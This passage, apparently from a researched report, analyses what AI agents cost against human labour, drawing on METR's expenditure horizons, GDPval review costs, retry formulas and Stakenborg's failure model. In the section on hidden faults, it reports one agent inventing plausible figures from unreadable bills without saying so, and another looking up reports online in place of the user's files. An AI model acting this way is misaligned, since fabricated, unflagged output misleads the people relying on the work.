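A narrower version of Ord's warning still holds. Getting the last gains in performance out of a given model can be very expensive, and a customer who sets a high budget for every task will pay for some long failures. But for tasks that agents complete, the reply's task-by-task costs are a better guide than Ord's hourly rates, and those costs don't appear to be catching up with wages. Neither analysis covers the GPT-6 models. METR's horizon page, last updated in May 2026, doesn't include them either, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours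 unreliable.

### When more money keeps buying improvement

Time horizons are measured on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much research and engineering work, such as making a program faster, has no point at which it is finished. For this kind of work, METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026, defined as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person when spending is below that budget and less when it is above.

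METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together produced a 9.8% speedup, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled up its estimates because they were too low for the six records in the interviews. From both sources, METR estimated around 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

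The estimate leaves out much of the thinking behind the records. One contributor spent around 500 hours over the year on background reflection and discussion, and some records drew on other people's published research. The estimate also leaves out computing costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous use of 32 H100s. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements, so both had an expenditure horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%.

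For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same speedup, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 bought about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. A person's progress stayed roughly proportional to spending over the range METR studied, so people overtake the agents at larger budgets. Starting a second agent doesn't avoid the diminishing returns if it can find only the same kinds of improvement as the first.

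Experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens the rest. If the same split held at Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300, the budget at which the agent had no advantage over a professional, the tokens would have cost only $330 to $990. Comparing the token bill alone with labour cost would therefore make the agent look three to ten times cheaper than the professional.

METR thinks its setup wasted computing and that a better one would lower the cost of each improvement, but it doesn't expect the horizons to change dramatically because the agents were running out of improvements to find. A person could deliver a 1.5% speedup for $3,750, so Opus 4.8's horizon can't go much above that unless the agent finds more improvements. METR's own check shows that the result depends more on the estimated price of human progress than on the wasted computing.

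| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A company wouldn't normally keep paying an agent all the way to its expenditure horizon. It would do better to switch to a person as soon as the next 1% from the agent costs more than $2,500. If *g(c)* is the agent's percentage speedup after *c* dollars, the saving at any budget is:

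saving = $2,500 × g(c) − c

The saving is largest at the switching point and falls to zero at the expenditure horizon. In a note of 24 July, METR (2026) describes a similar measure for benchmarks that adjusts a score for expenditure by subtracting the cost from the value of the result.

The starting record already contained some improvements by AI, which probably left fewer for the agents to find. The agents also worked alone in the experiment, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

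Some of the agents' speedup was of little use to the project. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the two best models' changes, and the maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The rejected ideas included a trick that froze part of the model once it was very close to the target. At $2,500 of human labour per 1% speedup, the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's work would have cost about $2,250, and GPT-5.5's about $1,250.

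## How much do failed runs, checking and poor quality add to the cost?

Failed runs and checking can cancel most of a model's price advantage over a person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with professionals in 44 occupations and found that GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper on raw cost, but only 1.18 times cheaper after including the cost of an expert reviewing each result and redoing the bad ones. Nearly all of the added cost is human time, so a lower token price hardly reduces it.

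### Cost per accepted result

An employer needs to know the cost per accepted result, which is all spending on runs and checking divided by the number of results good enough to use. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends nearly the same measure to finance chiefs and includes employee time, review, retries and rework in the total.

Let *c* be the token cost of one run, *r* the cost of checking the result, and *p* the probability that the result is good enough. Suppose the customer keeps trying until a result passes, and each attempt has the same chance whatever happened before. The first attempt always takes place, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These add up to an average of 1/p attempts, so:

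cost per accepted result = (c + r) / p

The customer could instead try once and, if the result is bad, pay a person *H* to do the task:

expected cost = c + r + (1 − p)H

This beats hiring the person from the start only if p is greater than (c + r)/H. Retrying has the same break-even point.

If a run costs $10, checking it costs $30 and a person would do the task for $120, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth using. At the labour cost of $60 an hour assumed earlier, those figures represent half an hour of checking for a two-hour task.

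| Chance of success | Retry until a result passes | Try once, then pay a person | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $53 | $70 | $120 |
| 50% | $80 | $100 | $120 |
| 33% | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 25% | $160 | $130 | $120 |

At a 50% success rate, the $80 consists of $20 for tokens and $60 for checking. Free tokens would lower the total to $60, but halving the time spent on each check would lower it to $50.

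Better models are also better value when checking is expensive. If checking each run costs $30, a model that costs $20 per run and succeeds 80% of the time would cost $62.50 per accepted result, while one that costs $1 per run and succeeds 30% of the time would cost $103. OpenAI uses this argument to promote its more expensive models, and the argument is sound where people have to check the work.

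### Repeated failures and missed errors

Retrying works less well when the same tasks keep failing. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, much like GPT-5 on the METR tasks described earlier. Its overall success rate is 50%. But after one failure, the task is probably one the agent can't do, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance of succeeding. In the example, that attempt would cost $40 and save an average of $20. Trying twice before paying a person would cost $110 per task, compared with $100 for trying once. If the attempts were independent, trying twice would cost $90.

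The formula also assumes that checking catches every bad result. If the checker in the example catches only 80% of them, 60% of runs pass, and the cost per accepted result falls from $80 to $67. Careless checking therefore looks like a saving, although one in six of the accepted results is wrong. If each of those errors later costs $320, the average cost rises to $120 and the agent has no advantage left. (People make errors too, so a full comparison would add the cost of theirs.)

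### What expert review does to the savings

The cost analysis in GDPval covers 220 tasks, which OpenAI took from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared unlabelled results from models and people. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which is worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes, or $86. GPT-5's tokens cost about 76 cents, less than a hundredth of the cost of the review.

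The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than the expert. A number below 1 means using the model cost more than not using it.

| Model | Results preferred to the expert's | Tokens only | One try, then the expert | Retry until a result passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

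GPT-4o had the lowest token cost and was the only model that lost money. For GPT-5, the last two columns correspond to savings of about 15% and 39%. Using labour cost instead of wages would barely change these figures, because it raises the cost of reviewing the output and the cost of doing the work by the same proportion.

The pass mark was strict, since a result counted as a success only if the grader preferred it to the expert's. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing results and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Their most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If 29% of all the results that did not win were bad or catastrophic, and an employer rejected only those, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82%. It would then be 2.4 times cheaper with one try and 3.4 times cheaper with retries. The quality an employer will accept therefore matters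 far more than the token price.

About 3% of the failures, or roughly one in 55 of all results, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The calculation leaves out the cost of these mistakes. If reviewers missed all of them, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the saving from trying GPT-5 once.

Some of the study's other simplifications make the models look worse than they are. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of reviewing human work, although employers often review it too, and assumed that reviewers don't get faster or improve their prompts after a failure. Other features of the study favor the models. The retry figures match a calculation from average success rates, which ignores the tasks that a model fails every time. The prompts were also unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers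 cut them to 42% of their original length on average.

### Cheap work with hidden faults

Wang, Shao and colleagues found larger savings in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), but left out the cost of checking. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, gave 16 computer tasks to 48 freelancers and four agents. The tasks included analysing data, writing and designing a logo. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is 96% and 90% less.

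The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's. Assuming half of Claude Sonnet 4's results were good enough, the agent would break even only if checking cost less than about $10 per task, which pays for ten minutes of checking at $60 an hour.

Ten minutes may not be enough to find the faults that Wang and colleagues describe. One agent could not read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A checker could find this only by checking the spreadsheet against the bills, which is a large part of the original job. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports a user had supplied and looked for reports online instead.

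Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from about three cases. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI, and freelancers handed over the whole task in only a quarter of those. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people with less expertise may be more likely to hand over everything, which could explain part of the slowdown.

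### Success rates at OpenAI

Newer models fail less often, but failures are still common. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for work that its researchers delegated to coding agents. In October 2026, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

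The type of work made an even bigger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of jobs writing code to run models for users. For a three-hour task at $60 an hour, the break-even limit for the run and checking combined is $142 at a 79% success rate and $45 at 25%. At 25%, the agent is therefore too expensive if checking takes more than 45 minutes, even if the tokens are free.

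These rates count any task that needed human help as a failure, which overstates the cost. In the six months before its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Stepping in can cost much less than redoing the work. Suppose a six-hour task costs $360 in labour, the run and checking cost $90, and the agent succeeds alone 35% of the time. If a person redoes the other 65% of tasks, the average cost is $324. If another 35% succeed after half an hour of help and a person redoes only the remaining 30%, the average falls to $209.

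OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worthwhile. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, the researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

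The Rundown AI also describes errors that reached the public. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. One missed error can therefore spoil several results, and an employer who checks and prices each result separately misses that cost.

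### Do long tasks become unaffordable?

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that failures make agents uneconomic beyond a certain task length, and that cheaper tokens can't change this much. The model, published in February, builds on Ord's suggestion that an agent's chance of failing stays constant for each additional hour of human working time. If *T* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the length of the task, then:

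P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

average number of attempts = 2^(t/T)

A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the number of attempts a model needs grows exponentially. Stakenborg assumes a five-hour horizon, 80 agent steps per task-hour at $0.22 each, and a labour cost of $150 an hour. Review adds 15% of the human rate for up to four hours.

| Task length | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person |
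|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $43 | $150 |
| 4 hours | 57% | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | $124 million | $12,000 |

The cost model probably underestimates the cost of review. For an eight-hour task, review accounts for only about $90 of the $597 total, even though the agent needs three attempts on average. If someone spent 15% of the task's length reviewing each attempt, the total would be about $1,050, nearly as much as paying a person to do the task.

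Combining Stakenborg's success rate with the break-even rule gives the longest task worth delegating:

longest task = T × log₂(h / (c + r))

Here *h* is the hourly labour cost, *c* is the cost of the run per task-hour, and *r* is the cost of checking per task-hour. The formula leaves out the small extra cost of processing a longer record.

| Assumption | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|
| Stakenborg's token cost, no checking | 15 hours |
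| Tokens ten times cheaper, no checking | 32 hours |
| Stakenborg's token cost, every attempt checked | 10 hours |
| Free tokens, every attempt checked | 14 hours |
| Horizon doubled to ten hours, every attempt checked | 19 hours |

Stakenborg is therefore largely right about cheaper tokens when people check every attempt. But without checking, a tenfold price cut would double the range. The effect would be similar with software tests and other automatic checks, because they make *r* small.

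The extreme costs in the model depend on a constant failure rate. If an agent becomes less likely to fail once it is well into a task, long tasks need fewer attempts. One way to represent this is to raise t/T to a power below 1. With a power of 0.7, a 40-hour task would take about 20 attempts instead of 256. The runs would cost roughly $19,000 instead of $243,000, but still three times as much as the person.

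OpenAI's success rates suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would imply. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. The 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks would then imply about 21% on four- to eight-hour tasks, but the actual rate was 35%. In March, the same calculation would have given 5%, and agents achieved 13%.

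This doesn't prove that agents fail less as they go on. Researchers may give agents only the long tasks that suit them, or each group of tasks may mix some that an agent can nearly always do with others it can't do at all. In the second case, the number of attempts needed has little to do with the average success rate, because the agent usually completes the first kind on the first try and never completes the second, however often it retries.

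Splitting the work can reduce the cost, because a failure then wastes only one part. Stakenborg calculates that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight parts would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times the person's to one or two times. The post's own figures suggest a larger saving. Twelve two-hour tasks would cost $1,125 including review, and eleven handovers at 10% of the hourly rate would add $165, for a total of $1,290, or about a third of the person's $3,600. The harder problem, which Stakenborg also raises, is that research, strategy and architectural decisions often don't divide into independent parts, and each new run may lack knowledge gained in earlier ones.

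Longer time horizons would help most. In Stakenborg's model, each doubling of the horizon reduces the average number of attempts to its square root. For a 40-hour task, three doublings would cut the average from 256 attempts to 16, then 4, then 2. Those doublings would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time Stakenborg cites.

Recent measurements don't show clearly how far this has already gone. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that one way of scoring disputed runs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of more than 270 hours. METR did not consider that figure or either of the two alternative figures robust.

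Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmark scores. For September 2026, the projected horizon of the best models, at an 80% success rate, was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies company estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when Naam compared the same models.

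Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Impossible tasks may also explain part of it, and Naam addresses this objection. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegated were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%, however short the tasks were.
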